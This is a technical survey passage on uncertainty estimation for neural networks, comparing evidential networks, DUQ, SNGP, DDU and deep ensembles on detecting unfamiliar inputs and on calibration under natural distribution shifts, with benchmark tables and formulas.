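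The number of examples makes no difference in any of these cases, because it multiplies the whole loss. Someone who had seen a million tosses would be sure that the coin was fair, but the evidential network's output would indicate near-total ignorance. So $u$ mostly reflects how consistent the labels are on familiar inputs, which is aleatoric uncertainty, and the loss doesn't constrain it on unfamiliar ones. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024, a different group from the developers of IVON) also questions whether the method measures what its users think it does.

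Prior networks have a related problem because the user fixes the same target sharpness for all familiar data, whether a class has ten examples or 10,000.

This standard is arguably too strict. Copying every training example need not reduce a deep ensemble's disagreement either, for the same reason as with dropout. To flag unfamiliar inputs, $u$ only has to be higher on them than on familiar ones. This is a fair defence of evidential networks as detectors, but anyone who makes it has to drop the claim that $u$ measures how much evidence the network has seen.

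Another remedy is to learn the spread from an actual ensemble. *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) describes training one network to reproduce the distribution of an ensemble's predictions, to try to keep both the ensemble's accuracy and its uncertainty. This gives the network a real target for the spread, but it requires training the ensemble first. Prior networks that aren't trained to match an ensemble usually predict less accurately than an ensemble does.

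Later work has also changed the Dirichlet approach. Gillis and Trappenberg list posterior networks (2020), which use the density of the data and need no OOD examples, and a 2025 method by Yoon and Kim that uses a more flexible distribution than the Dirichlet. A more flexible distribution lets a network express more kinds of uncertainty, but flexibility alone doesn't train the network to express its uncertainty faithfully.

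### Keeping unfamiliar inputs apart

Other single-pass methods measure how far an input lies from the training data. They measure this distance between the network's features, the numbers computed by its last hidden layers, because distances between raw pixels mean little. This fails if the network gives an unfamiliar input the same features as a familiar one, a problem van Amersfoort and colleagues call feature collapse.

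Classification training can cause feature collapse, in which different inputs get the same features. In one example, an input has two values, usually close to zero, and the label depends only on the sign of the first. A classifier can ignore the second value, so it gives (1, 1000) the same features as (1, 0). That is correct if the second value is the temperature on a distant planet, but if it is a medical measurement, a system should flag 1,000 as abnormal. It is impossible to tell from the training data which case applies, so any method that prevents feature collapse has to rely on the assumption that changes in the input matter.

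**DUQ** (deterministic uncertainty quantification), the method of van Amersfoort and colleagues, gives each class a centre $e_c$ in feature space and scores how close an input is to it:

$$K_c(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{\|W_c f(x)-e_c\|^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $f(x)$ are the features, $W_c$ is a trained matrix for the class, $n$ is the number of entries in $e_c$ and $\sigma$ sets the scale. The network predicts the class with the highest score, and uncertainty is high when that score is low. With $\sigma = 0.1$, an average squared distance of 0.01 gives a score of 0.61, and 0.04 gives 0.14. During training, each centre follows a moving average of the features of its class.

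To prevent collapse, DUQ adds a penalty on the gradient of the scores with respect to the input:

$$\lambda\left(\Bigl\|\nabla_x \sum_c K_c(x)\Bigr\|^2-1\right)^2$$

The penalty applies when a small change in the input changes the scores too much or too little. Penalising only large changes in the scores did not work in a two-dimensional test, because a function with constant output incurs no penalty. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation speculative, since the network could still be insensitive to input changes at right angles to the gradient.

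*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced **SNGP** (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process), which changes both the hidden layers and the output. Spectral normalisation limits how much each layer's weights can stretch the distance between two inputs. The networks also have residual connections, which add a layer's input $x$ to its output $g(x)$. If $g$'s outputs are at most half as far apart as its inputs, two inputs that are 2 apart end up between 1 and 3 apart after the addition, so the layer cannot map them to the same point. The guarantee weakens with depth, since ten such layers could still shrink a distance about a thousandfold.

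The output layer is an approximate Gaussian process. In the version of the formula in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025), the variance of each logit is

$$\phi(x)^\top(\Psi^\top\Psi+I)^{-1}\phi(x)$$

where $\phi(x)$ applies fixed random cosine functions to the features, and each row of $\Psi$ is $\phi$ for one training example. If $\phi(x)$ has length 1 and $n$ training examples share it exactly, with all the others at right angles to it, the variance is $1/(n+1)$. If no training example points even partly in that direction, it is 1. Given the features, this estimate does count examples, unlike evidential uncertainty.

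**DDU** (deep deterministic uncertainty), by Mukhoti and colleagues, keeps spectral normalisation and residual connections but trains an ordinary softmax classifier. After training, one more pass through the training data fits a Gaussian to the features of each class. At test time, low density under these Gaussians indicates epistemic uncertainty, and the softmax entropy measures ambiguity in familiar inputs.

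Mukhoti and colleagues designed DDU partly because neither DUQ nor SNGP separates the two kinds of uncertainty. In DUQ, a digit halfway between a 3 and an 8 can be far from both centres and get the same low score as a letter. When Mukhoti and colleagues trained DDU on increasingly large samples of digits, the density rose while the softmax entropy stayed roughly the same. This is the expected pattern, because more data should reduce uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs but not uncertainty about ambiguous ones. The density is not a count of examples, though, since copying the whole dataset leaves the fitted Gaussians unchanged.

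### Results against ensembles

Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained DUQ on pictures of clothing and tested whether it could separate them from handwritten digits. Its AUC was 0.955, compared with 0.861 for a five-network ensemble. The gradient penalty made little difference, as DUQ scored 0.948 without it. The penalty mattered more for separating CIFAR-10 from house numbers, where it raised DUQ's AUC from 0.861 to 0.927, compared with 0.933 for the ensemble. However, the penalty also lowered DUQ's accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%, while an ensemble reached 95.2%.

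DUQ was about four times faster than the ensemble at test time. It took about as long to train, at 103 seconds per pass through the data compared with 105 for all five networks in the ensemble.

Mukhoti and colleagues compared all three methods with a five-network ensemble, using larger networks trained on CIFAR-10 and averaging over 25 runs. Their AUCs, as percentages, are for three sets of unfamiliar images:

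| Method | Accuracy | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 95.98 | 94.44 | 89.39 | 88.42 |
| DUQ | 94.60 | 93.71 | 85.92 | 86.83 |
| SNGP | 96.04 | 94.00 | 91.13 | 89.97 |
| DDU | 95.97 | 97.86 | 91.34 | 91.07 |
| Ensemble, predictive entropy | 96.59 | 97.73 | 92.13 | 90.06 |
| Ensemble, mutual information | 96.59 | 97.18 | 91.33 | 90.90 |

DDU matched the ensemble at detecting unfamiliar images, but the ensemble classified familiar images more accurately. DUQ did worse than an ordinary softmax on every measure in the table. SNGP's advantage over the softmax was small, and there was none for house numbers. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), by SNGP's developers, reports better calibration, but in this comparison SNGP's calibration error after temperature scaling was 1.8%, about twice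 that of the softmax.

A harder test used networks trained on ImageNet and photographs from ImageNet-O, whose classes were not in the training data. With a ResNet-50, DDU had an AUC of 59%, compared with 55% for the mutual information of a three-network ensemble. Neither was much better than guessing. With VGG-16, which has no residual connections, DDU fell to 52% while the ensemble scored 57%. DDU's drop supports the idea that it depends on features that preserve distance.

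DDU's separation of the two uncertainties mattered most in active learning. Mukhoti and colleagues built a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. DDU reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels, while choosing digits by softmax entropy never got much above 50%, because it kept picking ambiguous ones. An ensemble that used mutual information also did well, but DUQ and SNGP did much worse.

DUQ has also been hard to scale. In *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022), it failed to reach reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet until spectral normalisation replaced its gradient penalty. With that change, its AUC for detecting house numbers was 88.7%, with an error margin of 6.3 points, compared with 89.6% for DDU and 82.9% for ensembles.

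### Flagging an input is not the same as predicting it

Postels and colleagues, in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021), criticised single-pass methods for weak calibration under dataset shift. This can happen in DDU because its density score can flag a blurred photograph, but the class probabilities still come from one softmax network and can be as overconfident as any other single network's. Mukhoti and colleagues advise against trusting the prediction when the density is low. That is enough for a system that can hand the input to a person, but a system that has to act anyway still needs a good probability. Unlike DDU's density score, an ensemble's averaging changes the class probabilities.

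Distance also measures something different from an ensemble's disagreement. Jain and Bates found that most of the epistemic uncertainty they estimated came from the random seed, and a method that trains only one network cannot measure how predictions vary between seeds.

The evidence on detection is still mixed. In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg rate DDU and DUQ among the best methods for detecting OOD inputs and note that both need much less computation than deep ensembles. They still treat deep ensembles as the standard for uncertainty overall. But when Mucsányi and colleagues tested several methods on distorted ImageNet photographs, DDU did worst. This may be because a ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features per image and ImageNet has only about 1,300 training images per class, too few to estimate how all those features vary together within a class.

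## Do the rankings hold on real-world shifts and on large pretrained models?

The rankings hold only for some kinds of data. Deep ensembles kept their 2019 lead on photographs from new cameras and on recordings from new laboratories. On retina scans from another country, mean-field variational inference did better when the system could defer its most uncertain cases. On text and graphs, ensembles did little or no better than a single network.

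### Why artificial distortions may mislead

Blurring a set of photographs changes only their sharpness, but using a model at a new hospital changes the patients, equipment and procedures all at once. A method that works on blurred photographs may therefore still fail there.

In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) made this argument against the 2019 comparison and tested uncertainty methods on intensive-care records. Their models used the first 48 hours of a stay to predict whether the patient would die in hospital. The two datasets covered 21,139 stays at a Boston hospital and 38,072 at hospitals across the United States. The researchers left a group of patients out of training, such as those with epilepsy or those admitted for planned treatment, and checked whether the models were less certain about that group. Apart from newborns, no group made the models noticeably less certain,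 whether they used MC dropout, Bayes by Backprop or any of three kinds of ensemble.

But patients from a group left out of training aren't necessarily unusual. If a model trained without epilepsy patients predicts just as well for them, it shouldn't necessarily be less certain about them. The results on corrupted records are harder to excuse. When Ulmer and colleagues multiplied one randomly chosen measurement by up to 10,000, most of the networks' uncertainty scores were worse than guessing at telling the corrupted records from the originals. This fits Hein and colleagues' proof that a ReLU network's confidence tends to 1 as its input grows.

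### Retina scans from another country

*A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (2019) warned that relying on the small regression datasets used in early comparisons could misdirect the field toward methods that don't suit large problems. It proposed testing on retina scans instead. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) extended this work to natural shifts.

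They trained ResNet-50 networks on 35,126 American scans to detect diabetic eye damage serious enough to need a specialist. They tested the networks on other American scans and on 2,929 scans from India, which came from a different population and different equipment. To simulate referral to a doctor, they removed the scans with the highest predictive entropy and measured performance on the rest. Each ensemble had three networks.

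| Method | US accuracy, no referral | India accuracy, no referral | India accuracy, 50% referred | India accuracy, 70% referred | India AUC, 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 88.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 85.4% | 55.4% |
| MC dropout | 90.9% | 86.8% | 88.1% | 88.2% | 65.3% |
| Deep ensemble | 90.3% | 87.5% | 92.4% | 90.1% | 67.4% |
| Mean-field variational | 85.7% | 84.1% | 92.1% | 92.7% | 93.0% |
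| Ensemble of mean-field networks | 87.8% | 87.0% | 93.7% | 94.0% | 94.2% |

Mean-field inference was the least accurate of these methods in both countries before referral, but its uncertainty estimates were the most useful in India. MC dropout did best on American scans at every referral rate, but referral helped it little on Indian scans.

Band and colleagues write that for most methods, referral in India worked no better than choosing scans at random. They base this on the AUC, which fell as the referral rate rose. Measured by accuracy, however, referral helped the deep ensemble. Referring the more uncertain half of the scans raised its accuracy from 87.5% to 92.4%, while random referral would have left it unchanged. But the figures imply that the ensemble misclassified about 10% of the scans in its most confident 30%, where a clinic would depend on its confidence most, and only about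 4% of those in the next 20%.

The usual check, AUC without referral, would not have revealed this problem. The single network's AUC was higher in India (92.2%) than in the United States (87.4%), so someone who looked only at that number might have thought the model safe to use.

The ranking changed again when Band and colleagues trained without the severe cases and tested on them. MC dropout reached 100% accuracy after referring about half of the scans, while the single network had to refer nearly 20 percentage points more. The other variational methods did worse than the single network. So the best method depended on the kind of shift, even for the same disease and architecture.

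### New cameras, regions and laboratories

Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, ran a broader comparison on six datasets from WILDS, a collection built around natural shifts. For five of them, they fine-tuned a pretrained network, meaning they continued its training on the new task. One of these tasks was to recognise 182 animal species in photographs from automatic cameras, with test photographs from new locations. The members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained weights and initially differed only in their last layer.

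| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 70.8% | 0.140 | 1.514 |
| MC dropout | 71.0% | 0.138 | 1.461 |
| SWAG | 73.3% | 0.117 | 1.317 |
| Last-layer Bayes by Backprop | 71.8% | 0.097 | 1.543 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 69.4% | 0.053 | 1.567 |
| Deep ensemble | 75.2% | 0.019 | 1.068 |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 76.3% | 0.014 | 1.026 |
| MultiSWAG | 76.2% | 0.033 | 1.009 |

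The ensembles were far ahead of every method that used one network, and the kind of network they combined mattered much less. Seligmann and colleagues trained six networks with each method and built three ensembles from them, each leaving out a different network, so any two of the three shared four members. The published error bars therefore understate the uncertainty in the small differences between ensembles of different methods.

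A method can clearly outperform the others and still be badly calibrated. When models classified land use in satellite images from later years than their training data, the single network had an ECE of 0.526 in its worst region. The deep ensemble roughly halved this to 0.271, but its confidence was still 27 percentage points too high on average.

SWAG was better calibrated than the deep ensemble under the artificial shift but worse under the natural one. On the most heavily distorted CIFAR-10 images, a single SWAG network had an ECE of 0.018 and the ensemble had 0.075. On the animal photographs, SWAG had 0.117 and the ensemble 0.019. SWAG's good result on CIFAR-10 looks partly like luck. It was underconfident by about four percentage points on clean images, and the distortions lowered its accuracy until it roughly matched its confidence. Seligmann and colleagues distinguished underconfidence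 from overconfidence with a signed ECE, which subtracts confidence from accuracy without taking the absolute value. They found that ensembling mostly made models less confident, which helps only if they were already overconfident.

Sørensen and colleagues tested two architectures on another natural shift, using sleep recordings from unfamiliar groups of animals. On recordings like those in training, a deep ensemble of ten lowered the Brier score only from 0.094 to 0.070 for one architecture and from 0.081 to 0.073 for the other. Averaged over the five unfamiliar groups, the ensemble lowered the score from 0.242 to 0.162 and from 0.215 to 0.187, respectively. Temperature scaling had almost no effect on these groups.

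Referral also worked better here than on the Indian retina scans. For the first architecture, the ensemble cut the error rate on the predictions that the system kept from 5.4% to 2.7%, averaged over all referral rates. But the ensemble's entropy separated unfamiliar recordings from familiar ones with an AUC of 0.81, while two older sleep-scoring programs reached 0.86 and 0.88, even though their probabilities were much worse. No method was much better than a single network at finding the moments on which two human scorers disagreed, and splitting the entropy into aleatoric and epistemic parts didn't change that.

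### How much depends on the architecture?

In 2017, Guo and colleagues identified depth, width, weight decay and batch normalisation as important influences on calibration in the networks of the time. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) examined calibration in newer image classifiers. The most recent ones were among the best calibrated, especially those that don't use convolutions, and their calibration worsened less under dataset shift. Neither size nor the amount of pretraining fully explained the difference, so the paper concludes that architecture is a major influence.

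A comparison on a single ResNet can fairly test the methods on that network, but the ranking may not hold on others. Averaging predictions helps an overconfident ResNet, but it may make a newer architecture underconfident if that architecture is already well calibrated.

Batch normalisation, a single component of a network, can cause much of the loss of accuracy under shift. It rescales the values inside the network using their average and spread, which normally come from the training data and may be wrong for images from another source. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images, Seligmann and colleagues found that computing them from the test images instead eliminated the loss of accuracy under shift and improved calibration. They then left this dataset out of their main comparison, because the loss came largely from batch normalisation rather than from the unfamiliar images themselves. The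 remedy needs a batch of test images, which a system that receives one image at a time doesn't have.

Graph neural networks are a more extreme case. They make predictions about things with connections, such as the atoms in a molecule or the points in a road network, and each layer combines a point's features with those of its neighbours. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, compared single networks with ensembles of five on eight datasets. They measured the gain as a ratio of likelihoods:

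$$\exp(\mathrm{NLL}_{\text{single}} - \mathrm{NLL}_{\text{ensemble}})$$

A ratio of 1.2 means the ensemble gives the correct answers 20% more probability, as a geometric average. Vieira and colleagues took about 20% as the typical gain in earlier papers, mostly on images. On graphs, the gain was below 1% for classification and typically about 5% for regression. It was no larger with ensembles of ten or under dataset shift. In predicting traffic speeds, the ensemble had an NLL of 2.39, worse than the 1.37 of a baseline that predicted the same Gaussian for every point on the map.

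The reference figure of 20% is too high for some of these tasks. On a dataset of molecules tested against HIV, the single network had an NLL of 0.115, so even perfect predictions would have raised the likelihood by only 12%. But on a graph of scientific papers, the NLL was 0.929 and the ensemble didn't lower it, although there was plenty of room for improvement. The same likelihood ratio is about 1.56 for Seligmann and colleagues' animal photographs. For the two sleep-scoring architectures, it is 1.20 and 1.08 on unfamiliar recordings, and 1.05 and 1.02 on familiar ones.

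Vieira and colleagues found that the members of a graph ensemble learned nearly the same function. They attribute this to the repeated mixing of neighbours' features, which smooths out differences, and derive a limit on how far the members can disagree. The largest gain, roughly 14%, came on a dataset where connected points tend to differ, which is consistent with their theory. But the ensemble's calibration error on that dataset was about twice the single network's.

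### Would another sample of data give the same winner?

A ranking can also depend on which examples happened to be in the training set. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, tested this on five regression datasets with between 30 and 500 training examples. For each size they drew 50 random training sets, trained six methods on each and scored them on a fixed test set. Their main score was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a proper scoring rule for numerical predictions:

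$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \bigl(F(z) - \mathbf{1}[z \ge y]\bigr)^2\, dz$$

$F(z)$ is the predicted probability that the outcome is at most $z$, and $y$ is the actual outcome. The score is lowest when the predicted distribution is concentrated at $y$.

They then fitted a statistical model to the scores. The table shows the resulting probability that MC dropout has a better average score than a deep ensemble. Some datasets had too few examples for the largest training set sizes.

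| Training examples | Artificial data | Kin8nm | Energy | Concrete | Yacht |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1% | 99% | 98% | 91% | 13% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 84% | 1% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 83% | 0% |
| 200 | 100% | 100% | 2% | 45% | – |
| 500 | 100% | 100% | – | 95% | – |

Dropout clearly beat the ensemble on Kin8nm at every training-set size and lost to it on Yacht from 50 examples up. On Energy, the better method changed as the training set grew. In the original deep ensemble paper, the ensemble had a much better likelihood than dropout on Kin8nm, but that test used far more data and a dropout network that could not predict a separate noise level for each input. Zhan and colleagues gave all their networks that ability, so theirs is the fairer comparison of the two methods, at least for small datasets.

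With 50 artificial examples, dropout was almost certainly better on average, but it would come out ahead in only 72% of new experiments of the same size. A paper based on one small training sample could therefore easily report the wrong winner.

Zhan and colleagues also claim that average scores hide the change of winner between 30 and 50 artificial examples, but their own averages show it. Dropout scored 0.240 against the ensemble's 0.223 with 30 examples, and 0.192 against 0.206 with 50. Their experiments used small networks and no dataset shift, so they don't cast doubt on large differences such as those on the animal photographs.

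### When a second pretrained network costs too much

In a 2024 position paper, Papamarkou and colleagues defended Bayesian methods for large models. Sørensen and colleagues cite it for the observation that most experiments in the field use standard benchmarks and images. Large language models are a harder case, because pretraining one is so expensive that few people can train a second for an ensemble. The remaining options are to fine-tune the same model several times or to treat only a small set of its weights as uncertain.

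Seligmann and colleagues tried both on text with DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. One task was to recognise toxic comments, scored on the demographic group for which each method did worst. The other was to predict star ratings from product reviews by new reviewers. Ensembles were no more accurate than the methods they combined and almost never better calibrated. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that this is because members that start from the same pretrained weights end up in the same region. That can't be the whole explanation, because the members in the animal task also shared their pretrained weights and trained for a similar number of steps, and the ensemble helped a lot there. The researchers conclude that the language task or the architecture is probably responsible, and acknowledge that the failure may be specific to DistilBERT.

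No method was both the most accurate and the best calibrated. Bayes by Backprop, applied only to the last layer, and a related variational method were the most accurate on both tasks. Bayes by Backprop took about twice as long to train as a single network, but it was no better calibrated than ordinary fine-tuning and was significantly more overconfident on the reviews. SWAG was the least confident method on both tasks, which made it the best calibrated on the comments but underconfident on the reviews.

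LoRA (low-rank adaptation) offers another small set of weights. It leaves a large weight matrix $W$ of the pretrained model unchanged and trains a correction made from two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million weights. With eight columns in $B$ and eight rows in $A$, the correction has 65,536. One can train five corrections from different random starts and average their predictions, which adds about 2% to the storage for that matrix. Another option is to fit an approximate posterior over $A$ and $B$ alone, using variational inference or a Laplace approximation.

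All versions of the model then share $W$. Averaging could reduce overconfidence from fine-tuning on too few examples, because the errors would differ between corrections. It can do little about a confident mistake from pretraining that the fine-tuning data never contradict, since every version is likely to repeat it. The DistilBERT results suggest that, for text, averaging won't always reduce even the overconfidence from fine-tuning.

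### Does disagreement shrink as models grow?

Training several large networks from scratch might not restore the disagreement either. Kirsch (2024) reports in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* that measured epistemic uncertainty falls as models become larger, an effect he calls "epistemic uncertainty collapse". He found it in simple networks, ResNets and vision transformers. He proposes that it happens because a wide network already behaves like an ensemble of smaller ones.

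An ensemble of ensembles shows why this would reduce disagreement. Suppose small networks estimate the probability that an unfamiliar image is a cat, and their estimates vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the estimates vary independently, the averages of groups of 16 networks have a standard deviation of only 0.05. The averages of two groups therefore agree closely, although the networks inside each group disagree as much as before.

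The groups can agree without having learned what the image shows. Each still predicts about 0.5, so the total entropy remains high, but the usual split now counts nearly all of it as aleatoric. A system that abstains when total entropy is high would be largely unaffected. A system that uses mutual information to choose which examples to label or to flag unfamiliar inputs would miss the image.

The arithmetic is more certain than the claim that wide networks work this way. Abe and colleagues found that a wider network and an ensemble improve predictions on much the same images, which is consistent with that claim. Kirsch also developed a way to break large models into varied smaller ones, and reports that this recovers epistemic uncertainty. If he is right, low mutual information in a large model may reflect the model's size more than how much it has learned about the input.
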